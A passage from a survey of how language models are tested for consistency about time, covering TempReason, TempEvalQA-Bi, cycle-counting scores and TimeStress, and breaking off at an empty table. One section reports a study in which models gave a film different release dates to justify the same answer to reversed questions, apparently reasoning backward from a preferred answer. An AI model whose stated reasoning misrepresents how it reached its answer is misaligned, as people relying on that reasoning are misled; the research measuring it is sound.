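Many of the positions are seats in numbered British parliaments. Tan and colleagues had noticed that a model asked what someone was before "Member of the 46th Parliament" can change 46th to 45th. Their own trained model, working from memory, got 51.4% of before-and-after questions about positions right and 0.6% of the rest. The date version gives no number to count down from, but it allows a different shortcut. Everyone who entered the 23rd Parliament in November 1885 has the same start date, so a model can learn from other politicians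 that "right before November 1885" goes with the 22nd Parliament. It could then answer consistently and correctly about St John Brodrick, one of the paper's examples of success, while knowing hardly anything about him.

### When the two questions are not equivalent

The test assumes that a date can replace an event without changing the answer, but this fails for Manuel Hartmann. He was under contract at TuS Koblenz until 30 June 2010 and joined Ingolstadt the next day, according to *Manuel Hartmann*, his profile on the German football association's website, so he was still a Koblenz player right after January 2010. A model that answered both versions correctly would give "TuS Koblenz" for the date version and "FC Ingolstadt 04" for the event version, and the test would count an error and a contradiction.

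The false January probably comes from the source data. Wikidata stores a date's precision separately from the date, according to its guide *Help:Dates*. There is also a report about year-only dates entered as 1 January on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's bug tracker. TempReason prints every date as a month and a year, so a bare "2010" would appear as "January 2010". Pelikan's dates at Concordia, January 1949 to January 1953, may have the same origin.

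This kind of error does more harm to "after" questions than to "before" questions. A TempReason entry reproduced in hakari-bench's *NanoRARb / NanoTempReasonL3Fact*, a test of search systems, has Wolfgang Herrmann succeeding Otto Meitinger as head of the Technical University of Munich in January 1995. Herrmann took office on 1 October 1995, according to a press release from TU München (2007). The wrong date does not change the answer to "Who was in charge right before January 1995?", which is Meitinger either way. But it makes Herrmann the intended answer to "Who was in charge right after January 1995?", when he would not take office for months.

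Accurate dates would not remove the problem entirely. Three further situations separate the two versions:

- **Gaps.** Patricia de Lille was mayor of Cape Town until October 2018 and entered South Africa's National Assembly in May 2019, according to the entry in hakari-bench's *NanoRARb / NanoTempReasonL2Fact*. Her next position after being mayor was the Assembly seat. Right after October 2018 she held neither.
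- **Shared months.** In the same collection, Mikhail Kasyanov led Russia's government until February 2004 and Viktor Khristenko from February to March. "Right after February 2004" could mean Khristenko or whoever followed him in March, while "right after Mikhail Kasyanov" can only mean Khristenko.
- **Overlaps.** Tan, Ng and Bing (2023), in *Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that 8.6% of TempReason's questions have several valid answers. If someone left two jobs at the end of 1948, a model may name one of them for the date version and the other for the event version, and the test will record a contradiction between two true answers. Overlaps can even make the gold answer impossible. Suppose a professor worked at one university from 2000 to 2010 and at a second from 2005 to 2008. If the list runs by start date, the second follows the first, but the date version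 asks about the time after 2010, when the second job was long over.

These problems affect the paper's main finding, that models do better with events than with dates. The event version of a question may contain a clue, such as the number of a parliament, and the date version may have a wrong gold answer. Some of the gap must therefore come from the questions, and measuring how much would require checking the dates in each pair. Wrong gold answers also matter more as models improve, because only a model that knows the real dates can be marked wrong for using them.

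Exact matching also distorts the scores. As in TEMP-COFAC, it can count two names for the same thing as a disagreement, so consistency and the joint score are both likely to be too low. The share of consistently wrong pairs can be too high or too low. For example, if a model answers "Cambridge University" twice and the gold answer is "University of Cambridge", the pair counts as consistently wrong although both answers are right.

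Bajpai and Chakraborty also report a factual score that gives credit for shared words, which raises Gemini's score from 36.4% to 47.5% for events and from 25.4% to 39.0% for dates. As with TEMP-COFAC's partial credit, some of that rise may come from wrong answers with similar wording, such as the 23rd Parliament instead of the 22nd. The researchers calculate consistency and the joint score from exact matches only, so neither allows for different names for the same thing.

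## Swapping "before" and "after": TempEvalQA-Bi

Yes/no questions avoid the trouble with names because there are only two possible answers to compare. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built such a test from TempEvalQA, a 2015 set of 294 yes/no questions about supplied passages. They kept questions that ask whether one event came before or after another, and asked each one again with "before" and "after" swapped. The result, TempEvalQA-Bi, has 224 pairs, or 448 questions. One question might ask whether the Hungarian cosmonaut Bertalan Farkas went into space before the American astronaut Jon McBride. The correct answer is "yes", and it changes to "no" when the question says "after" instead.

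The model receives the passage with each question, so a contradiction can't come from gaps in its memory, as it could in TEMP-COFAC or TEMP-ReCon. The model may still misread the passage, but misreading it the same way both times would produce two wrong answers that agree.

### Right twice, wrong twice or contradictory

Qiu and colleagues report two numbers. Their "accuracy" is the share of pairs with both answers right, which is the joint score J. Their "inconsistency" is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same word twice. Call that share X, so that the consistency score is 1 − X. In the remaining pairs, a share W, both answers are wrong. Every pair belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

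J + X + W = 100%.

With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 answered both questions correctly in 151 pairs (J = 67.41%) and gave contradictory answers in 61 (X = 27.23%), leaving 12 pairs in which both answers were wrong (W = 5.36%).

The same figures give the factual score, which the paper does not report. A pair that is right twice contributes two right answers. A contradictory pair contributes exactly one, because the gold answers are "yes" and "no" and the model gave one of those words both times. So

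F = J + X/2 = 67.41% + 13.62% = 81.0%.

The paper describes GPT-4 as solving about 67% of the questions, but that is the share of pairs.

The table compares some of the 2023 results with three ways of guessing. F and W are calculated from the published figures.

| Model or strategy | Right twice (J) | Contradictory (X) | Wrong twice (W) | Single answers right (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "yes" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
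| Toss a coin for each question | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Guess one order and stick to it | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, no examples | 0.15% | 99.85% | 0% | 50.1% |
| text-davinci-003, with examples | 33.93% | 62.05% | 4.02% | 65.0% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B, with examples | 46.42% | 48.96% | 4.62% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 64.29% | 31.25% | 4.46% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 67.41% | 27.23% | 5.36% | 81.0% |

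GPT-4 contradicts itself about as often as its error rate would suggest. Two independent answers, each right 81% of the time, would contradict each other in 2 × 0.81 × 0.19 = 31% of pairs. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, the same calculation gives 46%, well below the actual 62%, so that model gave the same answer to both questions in a pair more often than independent mistakes would explain.

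Qiu and colleagues also asked some of the models to reason step by step before answering. Contradictions (X) became rarer for every model they tried, but J also fell for LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-2-70B and the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B. Since J and X both fell for these three models, W must have risen, which means consistent mistakes replaced some of their contradictions.

### Answering with one word

LLaMA-2-7B gave the same word twice in 99.85% of pairs, averaged over three prompt wordings, which is equivalent to one non-contradictory pair out of 672. Random guessing would match its factual score of about 50%, but would produce contradictions in only half of the pairs. The published figures don't show which word the model gave more often, or whether it gave the same word across pairs.

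Later work found the same kind of bias on other yes/no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether or not "no" means disagreeing, while people tend to lean towards "yes". According to Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the direction depends on the model. They gave 29 models 14,320 questions about what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". Their main score, the competence floor, is a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" or on those whose right answer is "no", whichever is lower, so a model that always says "yes" gets zero. Only nine of the 29 models scored above chance.

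The competence floor would suit TempEvalQA-Bi, where each pair has one question whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". Accuracy on the "yes" questions is J plus the share of pairs in which the model answered "yes" twice, and accuracy on the "no" questions is J plus the share in which it answered "no" twice. The floor therefore lies between J and F, or between 67.4% and 81.0% for GPT-4. Reporting the two shares separately would give its exact value and show whether the model favors "yes" or "no".

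### Asking the opposite question first

*Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* tries to reduce contradictions by making the model consider the opposite question before it answers. The method uses three prompts:

1. The model writes the opposite question. For example, "Did they get married after they moved to Maine?" becomes the same question with "before".
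2. The model answers the opposite question.
3. The model sees both questions and its answer to the opposite one, then answers the original.

In the last step, the model can override its earlier answer. Kim and Hwang also tried reversing the answer to the opposite question, and generating several altered questions instead of one. Both variants did worse with Llama 3 8B.

They report accuracy over single questions, so their figures are comparable to F, not to Qiu and colleagues' "accuracy". The table shows their results on TempEvalQA-Bi when every prompt included three worked examples.

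| Model | Accuracy, direct question | Accuracy, new method | Inconsistency, direct question | Inconsistency, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 75.9% | 57.6% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 87.3% | 39.7% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8% | 88.8% | 36.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 93.8% | 20.1% | 8.0% |

The paper is unclear about what counts as inconsistent here. Its own definition includes any group with at least one wrong answer, but it also says that TempEvalQA-Bi already provides the metric, and Qiu and colleagues count only contradictions, where one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong. The reported results fit the second definition better. A contradictory pair adds one right answer to the total, and any other pair adds none or two, so the number of right answers and the number of contradictory pairs must be both odd or both even. Of the paper's 23 results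 on this dataset, 22 convert to whole numbers of pairs, and 19 of those fit this rule. Only about half should fit if a single error were enough to make a pair inconsistent. On the second definition, GPT-4o with the new method got both answers right on 201 pairs, contradicted itself on 18 and got both wrong on 5.

The broader definition does apply to MCTACO, a set of questions about things like how long events last or how often they happen. Each group contains up to 19 answers for the model to judge. With the new method, GPT-4o judged 90.4% of individual answers correctly, but 35.0% of groups counted as inconsistent.

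The new method does much better than direct questioning for all four models, but its advantage over other methods that use extra computation can be much smaller. When GPT-4o reviewed its own answers, it reached 93.1% accuracy and 11.2% inconsistency on TempEvalQA-Bi. In a single run, the new method got three more questions right and gave inconsistent answers to seven fewer pairs.

The new method also helped little when questions involved explicit dates. On TimeQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.0% with a direct question, 43.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 41.0% with the new method. On TimexNLI, which compares two time expressions, the new method lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 68.0% to 67.3%, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 74.0%. Kim and Hwang conclude that such questions require arithmetic. The rule that "before" excludes "after" is of little help to a model that has trouble comparing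 the dates.

### Reversed questions in later models

Contradictions have become much rarer in some later models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) swapped the two items and kept the relation the same. For example, one question might ask whether film A came out later than film B, and another whether film B came out later than film A. They used 4,834 such pairs, on subjects including release dates and geography, and each model answered every question ten times.

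The researchers counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. This was true of 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. These rates exclude occasional contradictions, so they are not comparable with X.

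Some models gave different release dates for the same film, which allowed them to justify the same answer to both questions. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model leans towards an answer first and then produces reasoning to fit it. They acknowledge that changing the question may instead change which facts the model recalls. Supplying a passage with the dates, as TempEvalQA-Bi does for its events, would help separate the two explanations.

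Sakhawat and colleagues also supplied the text, and tested more recent models. When a model gave the relation between two events in both directions, the two answers were not inverses of each other in 0.3% of pairs for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 6.4% for GPT-6-Luna, 21.3% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and 37.6% for Qwen3.7-Flash. Three of the four models failed often, even though this task should be easier than TempEvalQA-Bi in one respect, because both relations appear in the same reply and a model can work out the second from the first.

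*Temporal Token Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced models' answers about the order of events to a small number of attention heads, the components that control which words a model draws on at each step. Some of these heads attend mostly to time words and others to the marks that separate parts of the prompt. Adjusting the heads' attention improved performance. If these heads give "before" or "after" too little weight, the model processes the two questions in a pair almost identically, which would explain why it repeats its answer.

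### What the swap misses

Two events can also overlap. Bill Clinton was president of the United States from 1993 to 2001 and Tony Blair was prime minister from 1997 to 2007, so Blair's time in office was neither wholly before Clinton's nor wholly after it. The correct answer to both questions is "no", but the test would count that pair of answers as a contradiction.

This affects how the gold answers were made. If A came after B, it did not come before B, so a "yes" can safely be turned into a "no", but turning a "no" into a "yes" is not safe because the events may have overlapped. Pairs that are neither "before" nor "after" are common in stories. They make up 21% of event pairs in Sakhawat and colleagues' narratives under the strict definition, or 17% if an event that immediately follows another counts as "after". A third question, asking whether the events overlapped, would cover these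 pairs, and exactly one of the three answers should then be "yes". The formula F = J + X/2 would no longer hold, because two answers could contradict each other and both be wrong.

The test also doesn't accept "cannot tell" as an answer. For the LLaMA models, Qiu and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT* (Yuan, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) let ChatGPT answer "vague" and treated replies such as "Unknown" the same way. When ChatGPT said it was unclear whether one event came before another, it later chose a different relation for the same two events in 84% of cases, and 96% of those choices were wrong. One text was about George Lowe, who had just died, 60 years after helping Edmund Hillary towards the summit of Everest. ChatGPT said the text did not specify whether his death came after the climb, then answered "yes" when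 asked whether it came before.

A text that shows A came before B also shows that A did not come after B, so a model that is sure of one should be sure of the other. Answering "yes" to one question and "cannot tell" to the other is therefore inconsistent, though not strictly a contradiction, and a test that allows "cannot tell" needs a rule for such pairs. Allowing that answer also doesn't eliminate contradictions. When Arcuschin and colleagues let models answer "N/A", systematic contradictions became only slightly rarer for most of them.

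Swapping "before" and "after" cannot expose a mistake that the model makes in both directions, or a cycle among three or more events. *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency* (Kougia, Sedova and colleagues, 2024) found that models' predictions about medical events could be consistent but still inaccurate. In a more extreme case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's answers in the two directions almost always mirrored each other, yet 24.7% of the relations it gave did not match the gold answers. Comparing the two directions would have missed nearly all of those errors.

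## Putting many items in date order: counting contradictions

To look for cycles among three or more events, researchers take a list of dated items, ask a model which came first in every pair, and check whether the answers fit on one timeline. A list of n items has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four items give six pairs and twenty give 190.

### From answers to arrows

The model's answers form a directed graph in which each item is a point and each answer "X came before Y" is an arrow from X to Y. Because "before" is transitive (if X came before Y and Y before Z, then X came before Z), any item reached by following the arrows from X must be later than X. A path that returns to X would put X before itself, so every cycle is a contradiction.

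A graph without cycles always fits a timeline. At least one item has no arrow pointing at it, because otherwise we could keep following arrows backwards and, since the list is finite, eventually return to an item we had already visited, which would be a cycle. Placing the item with no incoming arrow first, removing it from the graph and repeating the process puts the whole list in order. A list of answers about order is therefore possible exactly when its graph has no cycles.

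Four events whose true order is A, B, C, D form six pairs and four triples (sets of three events). The table shows three models that make different mistakes.

| Mistake | Pairs right | Timeline | Cyclic triples | Fewest answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts D before A | 5 of 6 | None | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Puts C before B | 5 of 6 | A, C, B, D | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Reverses every pair | 0 of 6 | D, C, B, A | 0 of 4 | 0 |

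The model that puts D before A also puts A before B and B before D, which makes a cycle. It has a second cycle through C. The model that puts C before B has the same factual score but no contradiction, because its answers describe a timeline with two neighbouring items swapped. The model that reverses every pair also has no contradictions, although all its answers are wrong.

Reversing one pair in an otherwise correct set of answers creates one cyclic triple for each event that lies between the two. Reversing two neighbouring events therefore creates no cycles. These mistakes are likely to be the most common, since close dates are harder to tell apart, so counting cycles works best for catching reversals of events that are far apart in the order.

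If the model has answered every pair, checking triples is enough to detect whether any cycle exists. Suppose the answers run A → B → C → D → A. The model must also have ordered A and C. If it put A first, then A → C → D → A is a cycle of three. If it put C first, then A → B → C → A is a cycle of three. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. When some pairs are unanswered, checking triples can miss cycles. For example, if nobody asked about A and C or about B and D, the cycle of four contains no complete triple.

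### Closure: the older way to score a graph

Researchers were scoring graphs of temporal relations well before anyone asked chatbots about dates. Their problem was that two lists of relations can say the same thing in different ways. If the gold record has A before B and B before C, and a system reports A before C, a line-by-line comparison marks a true statement wrong. UzZaman and Allen (2011), in *Temporal Evaluation*, solved this with temporal closure, which adds every relation that the listed ones imply. They credit Setzer and colleagues with using closure in 2003, but changed how the score counts implied relations:

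- Precision = (system relations that follow from the gold record) ÷ (all system relations).
- Recall = (gold relations that follow from the system's output) ÷ (all gold relations).

Suppose the gold record lists A before B, B before C and C before D, and a system reports A before B and B before D. Both reports follow from the gold record, so precision is 100%. Only one of the three gold relations follows from the reports, so recall is 33%. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 50%. A later competition on building timelines used the same score, as its page *Tools* explains.

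Closure introduced the idea that answers about time have consequences for each other, but the score measures correctness and doesn't count contradictions separately. It also handles contradictions poorly, because a cycle implies every possible order among its members. UzZaman and Allen stored the relations in a structure that can't represent cycles.

### Counting cyclic triples

The obvious consistency score is the share of triples without a cycle, but random guessing scores 75% on average. Three pairs with two possible answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, and only two of them are cycles, one in each direction. Random answers are less likely to avoid cycles in larger sets. With k items there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) patterns, of which k! have no cycle, one for each possible order of the items.

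| Items in the set | Answer patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Chance of passing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |

An older statistic corrects for this by comparing the number of cyclic triples with the largest number possible. Kendall and Babington Smith devised it to judge the reliability of people who compare things in pairs, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied it to language models. Let sᵢ be the number of items that the model places after item i. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item comes before both of the others, so adding up sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2 over all items counts the triples without a cycle. Subtracting from the total gives the cyclic ones:

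T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is n(n²−1)/24 for odd n and n(n²−4)/24 for even n. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct order.

For the model that puts D before A, the four values of s are 2, 2, 1 and 1. That gives two triples without a cycle, so T = 4 − 2 = 2. This is the maximum for four items, so a single wrong answer reduces ζ to zero, the worst possible score. The same kind of mistake lowers ζ much less on a longer list. Twenty items have 1,140 triples, of which at most 330 can be cyclic. Putting the last item before the first, with every other answer correct, makes 18 of them cyclic, so ζ is still 94.5%. Random answers on twenty items would average about 14%, which is a far less misleading baseline than 75%, but scores from lists of different lengths are not comparable.

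Pokharel and colleagues also show how to ask fewer questions. If a tester asks each pair with probability p, they ask all three pairs in a triple with probability p³. The share of cycles among these complete triples is still an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. Asking half the pairs on a list of twenty items leaves about 143 complete triples.

Their main finding is that consistency within a run does not guarantee consistency between runs. For example, a program that picks a random order at the start of each run and bases its answers on it never contradicts itself within that run, but it gives a new timeline every time. When they had three models rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority, a Llama model was the most consistent within a run, while a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. Models may behave differently when ordering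 dates than when judging need, but the two kinds of consistency would still need to be measured separately.

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used sets of five items instead of three, and one of its tasks was to order events in stories. Of the ten models tested, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had the highest share of sampled sets without a cycle, 97.2%, but the lowest agreement with the human labels, 60.2% of pairs. Llama 2 7B had no cycle in 88.4% of sets, but swapping the two events in the prompt changed its answer in 44% of pairs.

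A model can get this combination by favouring whichever event the prompt names first. If each pair appears once, always in the order of some list, the model's answers reproduce that order and so contain no cycles. In the test narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues, answering "before" for every pair in list order is perfectly consistent and matches 60.7% of the gold answers. Asking about each pair in both orders exposes this bias, because a model that always favours the first-named event then contradicts itself.

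Asking the models to reason before answering didn't help. In the story task, it lowered both the share of sets without cycles and the accuracy for all ten models. For DeepSeek's chat model, the share of sets without cycles fell from 93.8% to 81.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.5% to 69.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the standard used in the reasoning varies slightly from one comparison to the next. These models are old, and the result may not carry over to models trained to reason.

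For events that last for a while, the graph needs both start and end points. Sakhawat and colleagues turned each relation into statements about these points, merged the points that a model labelled simultaneous, and looked for cycles among the rest. A small share of contradictory triples can make many timelines impossible. GPT-6-Luna's relations clashed in 2.83% of the triples checked, but only 138 of its 222 complete sets of relations (62%) fitted on a timeline. For Qwen3.7-Flash, 6.76% of triples clashed and 19 of 114 sets (17%) fitted. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did much better, with 0.12% of triples clashing and 212 of 242 sets (88%) fitting.

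### Counting the answers to change

In the four-event example, a single wrong answer produced two cyclic triples. Another way to keep score is to count the answers that would have to change before everything fitted. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, built their inconsistency score on this idea:

I = (fewest arrows to reverse so that no cycle remains) ÷ (n(n−1)/2).

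The researchers ask about each pair in both orders, so twenty items produce 380 answers and 380 arrows. The score is the number of arrows that need changing divided by 190, because no graph needs more than 190 changes. Each arrow disagrees with either a given order or its exact reverse, so one of the two disagrees with at most half the arrows. The score therefore runs from 0% to 100% and is twice the share of answers that need changing. It counts two kinds of contradiction together: cycles, and pairs in which the model's answer depends on which item the question names first.

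A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, since every pair would have arrows both ways. A model that answered by coin toss would give opposite arrows for about half the pairs, which alone would bring its score to about 50%, and cycles would raise it further.

#### An exact minimum and an estimate

Finding the fewest arrows to change is called the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every graph as graphs grow. Trying every order is impractical even for twenty items, which can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion ways.

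Lin and colleagues instead estimate the minimum by ranking the items by the number of arrows pointing at each, fewest first, and counting the arrows that run backwards. No order can give a count below the true minimum, so the estimate may be too high but never too low. In the four-event example, one arrow points at each of A and B, and two point at each of C and D. Breaking the ties alphabetically gives A, B, C, D and one backward arrow, which is the true minimum. Breaking them the other way gives B, A, D, C and three backward arrows.

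For twenty items the estimate isn't necessary. An exact method builds up the answer from smaller sets:

1. For every subset of the items, find the order with the fewest backward arrows.
2. To do so, try each member of the subset in last place. The cost is the number of arrows from that member to the others, plus the best result already found for the others.
3. The result for the full set is the exact minimum.

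A set of twenty items has 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets, and the method makes about ten million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds. The method is impractical for the largest set in the paper, 51 places in a geography test, which has over two quadrillion subsets, but all the date sets were small enough to handle easily.

#### When the truth is supplied

The general formula also allows for trusted facts that no correction may change. If there are none, it gives the score above. If the trusted facts settle every pair, only the true timeline is left, and the score is the error rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by n(n−1). A model that reversed every pair would score 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. The paper calls both scores inconsistency, so readers have to check which one a table contains. The results for dates use no trusted facts, and the paper gives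 no factual score for the same answers, so readers can't tell how many of the consistent timelines were true.

#### Results for dates

The researchers tested 12 models on three sets of 20 items each: artworks such as books and films released from 2000 to 2009, "ancient" figures such as the medieval writer Wace, and recent figures such as Steve Jobs. The models compared release dates for the artworks and birth dates for the people, and the researchers prompted them to give a step-by-step analysis before the answer. The table shows eight of the models.

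| Model | Artworks | Ancient figures | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.68% | 9.50% | 1.05% |
| GPT-4o | 4.21% | 13.68% | 1.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.42% | 18.47% | 4.22% |
| o4-mini | 14.74% | 14.74% | 3.68% |
| o1-mini | 21.93% | 36.84% | 14.48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.94% | 25.93% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.16% | 57.14% | 62.96% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.38% | 83.73% | 64.36% |

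DeepSeek-R1's 3.68% on artworks corresponds to seven answers out of 380, and o1-mini's 36.84% on ancient figures to seventy. The reasoning model o1-mini did worse than GPT-4o on every set, and Llama 3 8B did better than the far larger Qwen3-235B on both sets of people, so neither reasoning nor size guaranteed consistency. Coin tosses on twenty items would average about 82% with the ranking estimate, and the only score in the table that bad is DeepSeek-V2-16B's 83.73% on ancient figures.

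Some of the artwork errors may come from the questions. Twenty works released within ten years must include at least ten pairs from the same year, and the prompt accepts only "before" or "after". A model that could give every release year but no months would have no basis for choosing between them on those pairs. Each pair for which it gave the same word in both orders would require one change. Ten such pairs could add as much as 5.3 points, more than DeepSeek-R1's whole score on that set.

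Allowing "same time" as an answer would be fairer but would need a new way of counting contradictions, because ties create new ones. If A happened at the same time as B, and B at the same time as C, then A can't come before C. Among four items, all four triples can be inconsistent when ties are allowed, compared with at most two without ties, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017).

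#### Scores above 100%

Lin and colleagues checked the scores by recalculating them with an energy-based method. It gives each item a position x on a line and assigns each arrow from i to j a penalty of max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ), which is zero if i lies at least one unit before j. The method then shifts the positions to reduce the total penalty, and the score is the count of answers that disagree with the final order. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.982 across models and tasks, which the researchers take as confirmation of both.

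But for DeepSeek-V2-16B the energy method gave 102.11% on ancient figures and 112.11% on recent ones, although the true minimum can't exceed 100%. A score of 112.11% means that 213 answers disagreed with the final order. Reversing that order would have left at most 380 − 213 = 167 disagreements, or 88%, so the method's order was worse than its own reverse. The simple ranking had already produced an order that scored 64.36%.

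This probably happens because the method reduces the size of the penalties, not the number of backward arrows. If a model has put two items in both possible orders, the two penalties add up to 2 when the items are within one unit of each other, and to more when they are further apart. Many such pairs would pull the items so close together that their order would be nearly arbitrary.

The ranking method also sometimes failed to find the minimum score. For o1-mini on artworks, the energy method found an order with a score of 18.95%, about three points below the published 21.93%. The gap between strong and weak models is too large for this to matter, but small differences between neighbours in the table could change with exact values.

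### Knowing the dates but not the order

A model that looked up one fixed date for each item and compared the two would never produce a cycle, even if every date were wrong, so cycles are a sign that the model is doing something else. Lin and colleagues read the replies and found three main causes. Models gave the same event different dates in different questions, they were biased towards one answer (for example "before"), and they sometimes analysed the two items in reverse order and then did not reverse the answer to match.

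Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, directly compared how well models date events with how well they order them. They collected events from 1750 to 2023 from Wikipedia's pages about individual years and left out any whose description contained a year. Models dated events in one test and, in another, answered "True" or "False" to whether one event happened before another. The paired events were from the same year or 1 to 100 years apart.

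The last row of the table gives a baseline. Suppose a model gets each event's year right independently with probability p, orders a pair correctly if both years are right, and otherwise guesses the order at random. It would then order the pair correctly with probability p² + (1 − p²)/2.

| | GPT-4 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|
| Right year for a single event | 77.0% | 75.5% |
| Right order, 1 year apart | 56.9% | 50.6% |
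| Right order, 10 years apart | 70.1% | 57.8% |
| Right order, 30 years apart | 79.4% | 64.1% |
| Right order, 100 years apart | 86.6% | 70.4% |
| Yardstick for any gap of a year or more | 79.6% | 78.5% |

GPT-4 (a late-2023 version) reached the yardstick only when the events were about 30 years apart. Cohere's Command R+ stayed below it even at 100 years, when a wrong date would usually still be close enough to give the right order. The paper prints identical ordering scores at 1, 10 and 100 years for three of the other four models, which looks like a mistake in the table.

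The comparison is limited because the ordering prompt asked for only "True" or "False" and didn't ask the models to write down the two dates first. The results show that the models didn't use their knowledge of dates when answering directly, but a model might do much better if it stated both dates and then compared them. The study also can't measure ordering consistency, because it scored each pair separately against the gold answers and didn't check for cycles.

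A training experiment by Lin and colleagues supports the same conclusion, using a prompt that did ask for analysis. They trained Llama 3 8B on the dates of the items in their sets. The share of artworks it dated correctly rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency score on the same artworks fell only from 16.2% to 15%. For ancient figures, correct dates rose from 10% to 55%, and inconsistency rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20%. Qwen2 7B learned fewer dates, and its inconsistency on recent figures rose from 32% to 44% as its correct dates rose from 40% to 65%. The starting scores are lower than those in the main results, for reasons the paper doesn't give, so only the changes are informative. In both models, learning more of the dates did little or nothing to make the answers about order agree.

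## When a fact was true: TimeStress and medical guidelines by year

A model can put events in the right order and still give wrong answers about how long each fact stayed true. Barack Obama was president of the United States in 2011 but not in 1998, so a model that names him for both years is wrong about 1998. For questions like these, a good model changes its answer at the date when the fact changed and at no other date.

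Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with TimeStress, a dataset of 2,003 Wikidata facts about well-known subjects. Each fact was true for a single period of more than three years that ended before 2021.

### One answer under many dates

To build TimeStress, the researchers used GPT-4o to turn each fact into a question followed by its answer, then put different dates in front, as in "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". A date is correct if it falls entirely within the period when the fact was true, and incorrect if it falls entirely outside it. The comparisons leave out 2009 and 2017 for this fact because Obama was president for only part of each year.

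The years come from a window centered on the middle of the fact's validity period. The window extends five times the period's length in each direction, but no later than 2020. For each year, the researchers picked a random month, and a random day in that month. The number of correct dates for each fact is therefore the same at all three precisions (year, month and day), as is the number of incorrect dates. On average, a fact has 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates. These averages must apply to each precision separately, since 2,003 facts × 85 dates × 3 precisions is about 511,000, close to the dataset's 521,000 statements.

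The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the researchers measure how probable it finds the answer "Barack Obama" after the question with each date. It wins a comparison if the correct date makes the answer more probable than the incorrect one does:

P(Barack Obama | question, 2011) > P(Barack Obama | question, 1998).

Both dates in a comparison have the same precision. Two scores then summarise a model's results on one fact:

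- Win rate: W = (comparisons won) ÷ (comparisons made).
- Robustness: R = 1 if W = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The model's overall result on each score is its average over all facts. For a single fact, W rises with every comparison the model wins, while R is zero if the model loses even one.

### The gap between the two scores

Khodja and colleagues tested 18 open models released in 2024. The top five won between 72% and 83% of comparisons, where guessing would win 50%. The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B had the highest win rate, but Google's Gemma 2 27B was the most robust. Gemma won every comparison for only about 10% of facts when the dates were years, and for 6% across all three date precisions. Most of the other models stayed below 2%. The abstract in the workshop proceedings gives 11% for the best model instead of 6%, but both figures are far below the top five models' win rates.

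The win rates show that the models partly associated facts with the dates when they were true. On average, they gave an answer the highest probability for dates inside its validity period and steadily lower probabilities for dates further away. Niwa and colleagues found part of the mechanism using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They copied the model's internal state at the end of the player's name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This raised the probability of the player's club from the first year, lowered that of his club from the second, and barely affected his other clubs. A general signal for the year, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the effect was specific to the person in the prompt.

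### Why a strict score falls as comparisons multiply

Eleven correct and 74 incorrect dates make 11 × 74 = 814 comparisons. If the results are independent and a model wins each comparison with probability q, it wins all m comparisons with probability qᵐ.

| Chance of winning one comparison | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 814 |
|---|---|---|---|
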